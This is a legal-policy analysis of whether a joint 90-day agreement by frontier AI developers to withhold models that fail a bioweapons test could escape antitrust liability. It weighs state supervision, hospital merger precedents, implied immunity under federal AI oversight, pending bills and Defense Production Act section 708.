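In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney* (2013), a public hospital authority in Albany, Georgia, bought the main competitor of the hospital it already owned. The legislature had given such authorities a general power to acquire hospitals. The Court unanimously held that this power was not enough to exempt the purchase from federal antitrust law, because a loss of competition has to be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of what the legislature authorized. By then the sale had gone through, and other Georgia laws made it hard to undo. *Hospital mergers and antitrust immunity* (Garmon and Kmitch, 2018) found that prices in Albany jumped in the first year and then moved back toward those of comparable hospitals, while quality fell on many measures.

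A ride-hailing dispute is a closer parallel to AI. Seattle passed an ordinance that let drivers bargain collectively with companies such as Uber, relying on a state law that let the city regulate hired transport. The city lost on this point in the federal appeals court for the western states in 2018. Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?* explains that the state law was about safety and reliability and "said nothing about replacing market competition with collective bargaining". Developers who tried to defend a joint delay under an AI safety law would face the same problem. The Seattle decision also binds the court hearing *Buist*.

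### What supervisors must do

The Court has been even stricter about supervision. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, had declined to join the local clinic, and the clinic's doctors used a review of his work to try to remove him from the town's only hospital. Oregon required hospitals to conduct such reviews, but no state official could overturn a particular result, so the doctors had no immunity.

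*FTC v. Ticor Title* (1992) concerned title insurers, which protect property buyers against defects in ownership. The insurers set fees jointly and filed them with state regulators. The fees took effect unless a regulator objected in time, but regulators barely used this power. In some states, staff checked the arithmetic at most. Wisconsin once waited seven years for information it had requested about a filing, and the fees stayed in force throughout. The Court held that the possibility of a state veto did not count as supervision.

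*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) extended the supervision requirement to some state agencies. Practicing dentists held most of the seats on the board, which sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth or selling whitening products. Although the board was legally part of the state, its controlling members competed for the same customers, so it needed outside supervision, which it did not have.

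Under these decisions, a supervising official has to:

- have the legal power to reject or change the particular thing the companies want to do;
- judge its substance, with enough information to do so, and not only check that the companies followed the right procedure;
- make an actual decision, since silence does not count;
- have no stake in the market.

A court decides whether officials met this standard only after someone sues. The American Antitrust Institute (2017) concluded that licensing boards' fears of paying treble damages were unsubstantiated, but conceded that such a fact-dependent test leaves states uncertain. AI developers have more to fear than a dental board because they are wealthy private companies. They could lose their immunity if an official they do not control fails to act.

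### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places every safety duty on individual developers. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

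Nothing in SB 53 authorizes developers to make agreements with each other. The legislature listed competition among the things that transparency can advance, and provided that the law relieves nobody of duties under other laws. A defense lawyer's best argument would probably rest on a clause that requires each developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", since companies can hardly reach a consensus without talking. After *Phoebe Putney*, that clause is far too little to support a joint delay. The law also fails the supervision test, because the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but cannot approve or reject a release.

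SB 53 could still help the three developers by making the 90-day rule enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If each developer separately wrote the rule into its framework, the state attorney general could enforce it, which would make it firmer than a letter to the White House. It would still be fairly weak, because a developer can change its framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and $1 million is small compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

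Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's law therefore also regulates developers individually.

The main difference is that New York is creating an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make and enforce rules as broad. The office would be a sensible place to put supervisors, but it could not create immunity by writing a rule, because under *Southern Motor Carriers* the legislature would first have to adopt the policy.

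### How states have supervised hospitals

States have tried this kind of supervision with hospitals. A certificate of public advantage lets competing hospitals merge if state officials decide that the benefits outweigh the loss of competition. In return, the hospitals accept limits on their prices or profit margins and often make promises about quality. The state is supposed to enforce these terms for as long as the certificate lasts. Nineteen states had such laws in 2024, and ten mergers had gone through under them before Indiana granted its first certificate in November 2025. It did so over the objections of the FTC and Indiana's attorney general, according to The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*.

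FTC staff (2022) collected studies of several of these mergers. The FTC has a stake in the issue, since certificates take away its power to block a merger, but the results vary enough to be informative. The table shows price changes relative to similar hospitals.

| Hospital | Under supervision | After supervision ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Health, North Carolina | Up by at least 20 percent in one study, and by 25 percent on average in another | Up by a further 38 percent |
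| Benefis Health, Montana | About the same | Up by at least 20 percent |
| Southern Maine Medical Center | No statistically significant change | Up by almost 50 percent |
| Maine Medical Center, under the same owner but outside the certificate | Up by 38 percent | Up by 62 percent |

State supervision can fail if it is too narrow, as it did in Maine. The state limited the profit margin of the hospital that MaineHealth was buying, but not of the larger hospital it already owned, and MaineHealth raised prices there. Garmon and Bhatt (2022) studied four certificates in *Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers* and concluded that well-designed rules can hold prices down. Two of the four had badly designed rules, which the hospitals evaded.

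Rules that keep prices down may still worsen other outcomes. *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust* (Chun, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) compared seven supervised hospital mergers with 44 unsupervised ones, weighting the second group to match the first in how much the mergers increased market concentration. Relative to hospitals that did not merge, prices fell by 7.3 percent after supervised mergers and rose by 6 percent after unsupervised ones. But thirty-day death rates, which averaged 13.8 percent before the mergers, rose by 0.8 percentage points after supervised mergers and by 0.5 points after unsupervised ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the differences for heart attacks (0.9 points) and heart failure (0.7 points) were statistically significant.

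Chun and colleagues explain this by arguing that a hospital under a strict price cap earns less from attracting patients, so it has less reason to spend on quality. Among the supervised mergers, each percentage point of lower price growth was associated with a death rate 0.83 points higher. They estimate that the certificates saved $551 million a year in spending and cost $575 million a year in lost lives, valued at the standard rate. These totals are close, and seven mergers are a small sample. The two figures also seem to use different baselines, with savings measured against an unsupervised merger and deaths against no merger. Measured against no merger, the savings would be only about $300 million, which would strengthen the case for blocking the mergers instead.

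Supervision also tends not to last. In Garmon and Bhatt's study, all but one of the certificates expired or ended after the hospitals lobbied for repeal. West Virginia's legislature halved the supervising agency's funding soon after the agency approved a merger. It also removed the board members who had approved the merger and the staff who had evaluated it.

Tennessee has one of the more elaborate systems. Ballad Health was formed in 2018 from two competing hospital groups on the border with Virginia, and Tennessee supervises it through detailed written terms, a monitor, a compliance office and a scored annual review. KFF Health News reported that Ballad had missed most of the states' quality goals in recent years. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026) nevertheless found that the merger still benefited the public. The department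 gave no overall score for the year because it was changing the scoring system, which will weight quality at 40 percent instead of 20.

In March 2026 the Tennessee senate passed a bill that would let Ballad's certificate expire in 2028. After that, only price limits would remain, for five years at most. The FTC (2026) wrote to a state lawmaker that ending supervision while a hospital has no competitors is in many ways "the worst possible outcome for patients".

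The 90-day agreement would be easier to supervise than a hospital merger in one important respect. If the agreement lost its approval, the AI developers could go back to competing the next day, whereas a merged hospital remains a monopoly after supervision ends. But states struggled to control hospital prices even though prices are fairly easy to measure, and it is harder to check whether a model is too dangerous to release.

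### A statute for the 90-day agreement

A state that wanted to protect the agreement would first have to state plainly that it was displacing competition. The statute should authorize developers to agree to withhold, for up to 90 days, a model that fails an approved test for help with biological weapons. A general reference to "safety cooperation" would leave room for dispute over what the legislature meant. Felstead counts pauses, joint testing, incident sharing, pooled computing power and common standards as safety collaboration, and a legislature could easily support some of these and not others. The statute would also have to exempt the agreement from the state's own antitrust law, which *Parker* does not affect.

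The supervising office could then work as follows:

1. The developers file the agreement, the test and the failing score. The office holds a public hearing and approves, changes or rejects them in a written decision. Nothing takes effect before then.
2. A developer whose model fails sends the results to the office and not to its competitors.
3. The office checks the results within ten days and decides, with reasons, whether the delay applies. If it makes no decision, the developer is free to release the model.
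4. The office can end a delay early if the developer has fixed the problem.
5. The office reviews the whole arrangement every year, and the approval expires after three years unless the office renews it.

The rule about silence reverses the one in *Ticor*, so an agreement lapses if the office neglects it. Understaffing would therefore reduce public safety somewhat, but it would not leave the developers with a delay that nobody had approved. A developer could still hold the model back on its own during those ten days.

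The experience with hospitals suggests that the statute should protect a narrow range of conduct but that supervisors should monitor more than that conduct. The statute should exclude agreements on prices, customers or the release of models that pass. MaineHealth took advantage of a hospital that no one was monitoring, so the office should also check whether developers raise prices or let older products deteriorate while a new model is delayed.

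A state willing to do all this could instead order the delay itself, since companies that obey a legal order have not conspired. The Supreme Court applied that reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), where landlords had challenged the city's rent ceilings as price-fixing. A mandatory 90-day rule would need no state-action immunity and would bind developers who refused to sign. Under the agreement, however, the developers could propose a better test without waiting for new legislation. They could also promise to delay a model's release everywhere, whereas a state that tried to control sales outside its borders would face a constitutional challenge.

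### Other governments

State-action immunity can protect conduct that affects other states. In *Parker*, the Court upheld California's raisin program even though most of the raisins were shipped out of state. But the immunity applies only to federal antitrust law. The attorney general of Texas could still sue under Texas law on behalf of customers who had waited for a model, and California's approval would not necessarily be a defense. Ballad needed certificates from both Tennessee and Virginia because it has hospitals in both states. AI developers sell in every state, so they might need approval from many more.

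Foreign governments have even less reason to defer to a state official's approval. The European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission could apply that ban to a delay that affected European customers. Developers could limit the delay to the United States, but then a model that had failed a bioweapons test would be on sale abroad.

The federal government may also try to overturn the state laws that immunity would depend on. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes President Trump's December 2025 executive order as an attempt "to wrest control of AI regulation away from the states". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop SB 53 from taking effect or Hochul from signing the RAISE Act and its amendments. But the Justice Department can challenge state laws in court, and Congress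 can override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress broadly preempted state regulation of AI, a supervision statute would probably be preempted too, and developers in the middle of a joint delay would have to stop relying on it immediately.

### Does a state know enough?

Supervisors would have to judge whether a developer had tested its model properly and whether the failing score was sensible. Few people can do this, and many of them work for the developers or for evaluators the developers pay. After *Dental Examiners*, a state could not hand the decision to a panel of the companies' safety staff. It could hire an outside laboratory to repeat the tests, but an official would still have to understand the results well enough to reject them.

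California has so far chosen not to build much of this capacity. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" compared with the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030 and send summaries of the findings to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the legislature dropped the requirement. New York's new office has yet to begin enforcing its law. Much of the relevant knowledge about biological weapons is classified and belongs to the federal government, so a state office might need federal help to judge the test at the center of the 90-day agreement.

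## Does federal regulation of AI displace antitrust law?

The federal government already tests frontier models before release, so the three developers could argue that AI has become a federally regulated industry and that its regulators, not an antitrust court, should judge their 90-day agreement. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument, which they call implied immunity, but only where antitrust law and a federal regulatory scheme clearly conflict. Federal oversight of AI creates no such conflict at present, mostly because developers take part in it voluntarily.

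### Three cases about Wall Street

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone wires to firms that did. In 1959 the Exchange told its members to disconnect him and refused to explain why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court said that a joint refusal to deal is ordinarily illegal per se. But the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made exchanges responsible for policing their members, which is hard to do without some joint action. The Court held that the Act displaces antitrust law only as far as necessary for the Act to work. The Exchange lost because it could have policed its members just as well after giving Silver notice and a hearing. It also mattered that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no power to review the decision, so an antitrust suit was the main check on it.

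The Exchange did better when the SEC actually controlled the conduct at issue. Its members had long charged fixed commissions, which would normally be price-fixing and illegal per se, but in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) the Court found them immune. Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates, and the SEC had reviewed proposed changes for years. That power would have been meaningless if antitrust courts could forbid what the SEC was entitled to allow. By the time the Court ruled, the SEC had abolished fixed commissions in favor of competitive rates, which helped the Exchange because it showed that the SEC could refuse to allow them.

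The modern test comes from *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). The defendants were investment banks that had jointly sold new shares in several hundred technology companies. Investors accused them of "laddering", or making buyers of popular new shares promise to buy more later at escalating prices, as Troutman's *Supreme Court Finds Implied Antitrust Immunity in IPO Laddering Dispute* explains. The Court ruled for the banks by seven votes to one, using four factors:

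1. A regulator has legal authority to supervise the conduct in question.
2. The regulator actually uses that authority.
3. Applying both bodies of law would risk conflicting guidance, requirements or standards of conduct.
4. The conflict would affect practices squarely within the area that the regulatory law seeks to govern.

According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the Court thought the first, second and fourth factors were beyond reasonable dispute. The third was harder because the SEC also disapproved of laddering, so securities and antitrust law did not seem to conflict. But the SEC lets banks cooperate on a share offering and ask investors about their future plans, and those questions are hard to distinguish from laddering. Juries across the country would make the distinction differently, and banks that feared treble damages would avoid conduct the SEC wanted to permit.

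In *Credit Suisse First Boston Ltd. v. Billing*, the Justice Department proposed a compromise that would let investors sue if their claims did not rest on permitted cooperation, or on conduct "inextricably intertwined" with it. The Court thought this would not prevent the mistakes it was worried about. For an industry that qualifies, immunity under *Credit Suisse* can therefore cover even conduct that the regulator forbids. But a company does not qualify merely because its industry is heavily regulated, as the Congressional Research Service (2007) pointed out in a report on the case.

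### Voluntary planning and saving clauses

*National Gerimedical* is a closer precedent for AI than any of the securities cases. In 1974 Congress set up a network of local planning agencies to discourage communities from building unneeded hospital beds. The Kansas City agency concluded that its area already had too many. National Gerimedical built a new hospital without seeking the agency's approval, and the health insurer Blue Cross refused to accept it as a participating hospital. When the hospital sued, Blue Cross argued that it was only carrying out the federal planning policy.

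The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defense in *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981). It accepted that Blue Cross might have acted with "only the highest motives", but no official had ordered or approved the refusal. Because Congress had left the planning process voluntary, a private insurer could not enforce it and then claim immunity. The Court acknowledged that some conduct would have to be immune for planning agencies to use the powers Congress had given them. An AI developer that could point to an agency decision made under such a power would have a better case than Blue Cross did.

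Congress can also rule out implied immunity with a saving clause, a provision that preserves the effect of other laws. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors under detailed rules. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said that such detailed regulation would have been a good candidate for implied immunity. But Congress had provided that nothing in the Act would "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws, so the Act created no implied immunity.

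Verizon still won the case, in which a rival's customer claimed that it had broken the Sherman Act by giving competitors poor access to its network. The Court held that the Sherman Act generally does not require a company to help its rivals, and it saw little reason to add such a duty where a regulator was already dealing with the problem. This reasoning would do little to help AI developers, because their 90-day agreement is a contract between competitors not to sell, and a plaintiff could challenge it without asking for a new antitrust duty.

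A saving clause has to mention antitrust law to rule out implied immunity. The securities statutes preserve other legal remedies in general terms, and Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter in *Credit Suisse*, would have let the investors sue on that basis. The majority did not accept that argument. If Congress passes an AI law, the presence or absence of one sentence about antitrust could therefore determine whether implied immunity is available.

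### Federal AI oversight under the four factors

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out the current approach. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack computer systems. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

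The government also tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with CAISI since August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often provided versions with weakened safeguards so that evaluators could see the models' capabilities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

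The developers would have little evidence for the first *Credit Suisse* factor, regulatory authority. Neither the order nor the testing agreements let an official forbid a release or approve an agreement between rivals, and the president could not have created such powers over private companies without a basis in statute. The Commerce Department has power over exports, and in June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The controls lasted 18 days. They are the best evidence that federal officials can restrict a frontier model, but the power to control exports does not include the power to supervise an agreement between developers to delay a domestic release.

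The second factor is whether the regulator uses its authority. By the time of *Credit Suisse*, the SEC had spent decades writing rules and bringing cases. The government tests a lot of AI models, but officials "are not blocking releases", according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), published in May. In August, five Democratic senators complained that oversight of frontier models was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to the office of Sen. Mark Warner. The senators belong to the opposition party, but a court would still have trouble finding a settled regulatory practice.

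There is also no conflict under the third factor. A developer can submit its model to the NSA or CAISI without promising its rivals anything, so it can satisfy both the government and the Sherman Act. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes the nearest thing to a conflict. Suppose several developers are willing to give the government more than 30 days, but each fears losing ground if it waits alone. A joint promise to wait would give officials more time for testing, but antitrust law may forbid it. The writers advised the sponsors of a proposed exemption, so they have an interest in showing that this problem exists. *National Gerimedical* supports them, however, because Blue Cross was also pursuing a federal goal by means that no federal agency had required.

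The developers' position on the fourth factor depends on which danger they are worried about. A delay over a model's hacking ability would at least concern the subject of the executive order, but the 90-day agreement is about biological weapons, which the order's classified tests do not cover. CAISI works on a broader range of national security risks, but it has no regulatory law of its own that could cover a joint delay. The companies' joint commitment of September 2026 would not change any of these answers, because it is also voluntary.

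### Would the bills in Congress change the answer?

On 29 September 2026, a Republican objection on the Senate floor blocked a mandatory-review bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Warner promised to keep pushing it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Whether compulsory review would make AI a regulated industry depends largely on the reviewers' powers. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* analyzes Warner's Secure AI Act, which would require developers to give the government access to covered models. The government could not block a release or make a developer fix problems found in testing. The NSA would share guidance, but developers would not have to follow it.

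A law like that would improve the developers' argument only slightly. Officials would know that a model had failed, but the developer would still decide whether to release it and whether to agree with competitors to delay the release. The conflict that *Credit Suisse* requires would probably arise only if Congress gave an agency power over the agreements themselves, as it gave the SEC power over commission rates.

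Other proposals go further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether a bipartisan bill would appear before the November election. In the House, Ted Lieu of California is sponsoring a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

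None of this had become law by early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills still in committee while members planned for the new Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them to revive them.

### Obeying an order is not agreeing with a rival

A federal power to stop a model could protect developers more simply than implied immunity. Implied immunity excuses an agreement that Section 1 would otherwise cover, but developers who follow a federal mandate, like those who follow a state one, have made no agreement that needs excusing, so no one has to infer what Congress intended about antitrust. A binding federal order would also override any state antitrust law that conflicted with it.

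Felstead says the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require frontier developers to stop development when a model crosses specified capability thresholds. This would remove most of the antitrust problem. It would also give each developer good reason to expect its competitors to stop in the same circumstances, which separate letters to the White House could not do.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the secretary of commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. One of these is giving someone help with a biological weapon when that help is not publicly available.

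| | The 90-day agreement | An order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A model fails the agreed test | The secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Whom it binds | The three signatories | The named developer and its affiliates, and anyone who knowingly acts with them |
| How long it lasts | 90 days | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time if the secretary renews it |
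| How it can end early | Only if the contract allows it | The developer meets the conditions in the order, or wins a hearing or a court case |
| Penalty for breach | Whatever the contract provides | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for willful violations |
| Section 1 risk | High | None for obeying the order |

The FRONTIER Act would do less than Felstead's proposal to reassure developers about each other. An order would cover one developer's model, along with modified versions and later models trained largely on its outputs. A rival with an equally dangerous model could keep selling it until the secretary made a separate finding. A model might also fail a bioweapons test without creating an imminent risk, and developers could then be tempted to cover such cases with their own agreement. The bill has no antitrust exemption for such an agreement. It does give licensed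 auditors immunity from some lawsuits, so a court might well conclude that its drafters knew how to grant legal protection and had chosen not to extend it to agreements between developers. The bill also leaves generally applicable state laws in place, which would normally include state antitrust laws.

A federal mandate protects companies from antitrust liability only for the conduct it requires. If an order lasted 90 days and three developers agreed to wait 120, a subscriber could sue over the extra 30 days. Companies would face a similar risk wherever the law left them a choice. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require each large developer to write its own safety framework and identify its own risk thresholds. If competitors met and settled on a common threshold, that would be an agreement under antitrust law, even though the FRONTIER Act required each of them to set a threshold.

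Felstead concedes that a statute is the least likely solution in the near term and would raise difficult design questions. Anthropic listed some of them when it discussed a pause: what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The company also acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to judge when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. Congress could grant the authority quickly, but the ability would take longer to develop. Officials must also be willing to use the authority. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. His commerce secretary might never issue an order, and under the FRONTIER Act no other federal official could stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

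Legislation also tends to go out of date. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would nearly triple in the 180 days the FRONTIER Act would give officials to write the first rules for safety frameworks. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. If a developer learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the secretary could not stop it without a new law. Competitors with a private agreement, by contrast, could rewrite their test in a week.

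Finally, an American stop rule would directly bind only developers within reach of American law. One of Anthropic's conditions for a useful pause is that well-resourced labs in several countries stop under the same terms. Congress could order American companies to stop, but it would need a treaty, or similar laws abroad, to assure them that a competitor in China had stopped too.

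## Can the Defense Production Act cover AI safety agreements?

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could perhaps protect the 90-day agreement without a new law, but only if the president wanted it to. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help industry supply the Korean War, and modeled it on emergency powers from the Second World War. Most of the Act is about obtaining goods. The president can, for example, require companies to fill defense orders first, or lend them money to expand production. Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust lawsuits. Recent administrations have used it to seek more medical supplies, nuclear fuel and munitions, whereas the 90-day agreement would keep a product off the market.

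### How an agreement takes effect

Companies cannot simply sign a contract and send it in for approval, because the government has to start the process. The text of section 708 in the U.S. Code sets out these steps:

1. The president finds that some situation "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to the programs that prepare for it.
2. The president can delegate the remaining work to an official in a Senate-confirmed post. That official's agency needs rules for making and carrying out agreements. The attorney general must approve the rules, and the agency must publish them at least 30 days before they take effect.
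3. The official consults the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and may go ahead only with the attorney general's approval.
4. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official chairs. The attorney general and the chairman of the FTC attend or send someone. The official announces each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least seven days ahead. Outsiders may attend unless the discussion involves something like classified information or trade secrets, and the chair sends a verbatim transcript to both antitrust agencies.
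5. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary, and sends a copy to Congress.
6. The attorney general consults the chairman of the FTC and finds in writing that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement, or with none. The agreement can take effect once the attorney general publishes this finding.
7. The companies adopt plans of action, which are written methods for carrying out the agreement. Each plan needs its own certification and finding.
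8. A federal employee attends every meeting about carrying out the agreement. The companies keep records and let officials inspect them, while the Justice Department and the FTC watch for harm to competition.
9. The agreement expires after five years unless the official and the attorney general both renew their approval. Either of them can change or end it sooner.

The attorney general can therefore stop an agreement before it starts by refusing to approve the rules, the first consultation or the final text. Section 708 makes an exception for emergencies in which an event has degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure. If the president personally determines that a particular agreement is necessary, the official can approach companies without first consulting the antitrust agencies. This exception would not help developers whose model had failed a test but had not yet harmed anyone.

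### What the defense covers

Companies that follow this procedure have a defense to civil and criminal cases under the federal antitrust laws and "any similar law of any State". This is a big advantage over state supervision, because a single approval could protect the developers from suits by the attorney general of Texas and by subscribers in California.

The Defense Production Act's antitrust protection is an affirmative defense, so the company must prove that its conduct fell within an approved agreement or plan, that it obeyed the statute and the agency's rules, and that it kept to the agreement's terms. It must also prove that the president or the president's delegate "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. Even then, the defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws".

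Much of the proof would be easy because the approvals and transcripts are government records, but proving supervision would take more work. Congress added the words "actively supervised" in 1991, eleven years after *Midcal* made active supervision part of the test for state-action immunity, so a court might well draw on the state-action cases. If it did, an official who filed the developers' test results without reading them would leave the developers exposed to antitrust liability, as state regulators left the title insurers in *Ticor*.

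Developers could also lose the defense through carelessness. As with a federal order, they would have no protection for any delay beyond the approved 90 days. The defense also would not cover an informal conversation about prices. If the attorney general ended the agreement, the defense would not cover anything the companies did afterward.

The defense also covers the talks that lead to an agreement. This would help with a problem in *Buist*, where the plaintiffs are using Amodei's remark about a waiver against the companies. Under section 708, executives could discuss a possible delay with officials present, and the defense would apparently protect the discussion even if the attorney general later rejected the draft. But the president must have initiated the agreement, so the four defendants could not use section 708 to protect anything they said to each other in September 2026.

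Section 708 also gives a company a defense against contract claims if it broke the contract mainly because of something it did under an approved agreement during an emergency, although it must still try to limit the customer's losses. A developer might need this defense if an agreement delayed a model it had promised a business customer by March. Section 708 has no such defense for other claims, such as consumer fraud.

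### Does section 708 expire?

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding law, moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed the law in early September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Congress had only a few working days left to pass another extension when Trapnell (2026) described the negotiations on 30 November in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

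Section 708 does not expire. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it among four sections exempt from the expiry clause. Congress let the other powers lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Section 708 stayed in force during the second lapse, and an approved agreement would stay in force during another.

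A lapse could still cause trouble in court. The section that defines "national defense" does expire, so a judge might have to use the term's narrower ordinary meaning. A plaintiff could also cite a 1975 law under which the Act gives no immunity for conduct after its "expiration or repeal". The developers would have a good answer to this, because an Act with several sections still in force has not expired.

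### Medical supplies, uranium and rocket motors

The government has rarely used section 708. One agreement, which first took effect in 1997, lets shipping companies plan with the government how to move military cargo in an emergency.

The pandemic agreement came together fairly quickly. On 27 March 2020 President Trump delegated his section 708 powers over the response to COVID-19 to the secretaries of health and homeland security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, already had rules from 1981, and its agreement took effect that August. Manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies used it to coordinate information sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the agreement achieved, because FEMA was also buying supplies, allocating them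 and acting against hoarders. FEMA later acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff to manage its use of the Act, which matters because the defense depends on active supervision.

The nuclear fuel agreement took longer. In May 2025 the president ordered the energy secretary to seek agreements with American nuclear companies, which depend heavily on foreign uranium. The Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025) set out the department's rules for such agreements, which took effect on 24 September. The department skipped the usual advance comment period because it considered the matter urgent. It then organized the companies into a consortium and revised the agreement within months.

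On 17 April 2026 the Antitrust Division made the required finding for the revised voluntary agreement. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) describes three plans of action, each with its own committee. One covers mining, conversion and enrichment, another fuel fabrication, recycling and reactors, and the third workers, supply chains and finance. The government had achieved little on fuel by then. Ted Garrish, the Department of Energy's assistant secretary for nuclear energy, was still "looking forward to rapid progress on near term goals" in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement* (2026).

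The munitions plans were at an earlier stage in June 2026. On 11 June the president found that bottlenecks in the industry might threaten national defense, and delegated his powers to the secretary of war (the head of the Pentagon). The determination in the Federal Register (2026) names no companies. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said he had been pushing for the idea for nine months. He wanted to bring all ten or twelve makers of solid rocket motors into one room and let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). The finding only opened the process, and the suppliers would still need an approved agreement before they could carry out any joint plans under the defense.

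### Taking the 90-day agreement through the procedure

If the president wanted to protect the three developers' agreement, he would first find that AI models able to help someone make a biological weapon may pose a direct threat to national defense. The words "may pose" set a low bar, and courts are reluctant to second-guess a president on defense. The finding need not be explicit. The Department of Energy concluded that the president had "effectively made" one by signing his nuclear order. His June 2026 order on frontier AI would probably not serve as the finding here, because its tests concern hacking.

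The commerce secretary would be a natural choice to run the process, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The president could not delegate the work to the Super Intelligence Force as a body, because section 708 allows delegation only to an individual in a Senate-confirmed post. The Commerce Department might not need to write new rules, because it concurred in FEMA's rules in 1981. If lawyers thought those rules unsuitable, the department would have to publish its own and wait at least a month.

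The three developers would then meet with officials from the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the FTC. The commerce secretary could close any session about how a model might help someone make a pathogen, but would still have to announce the meeting and arrange a transcript. Anyone who thought the government was withholding too much could ask the federal court in Washington to order the records released.

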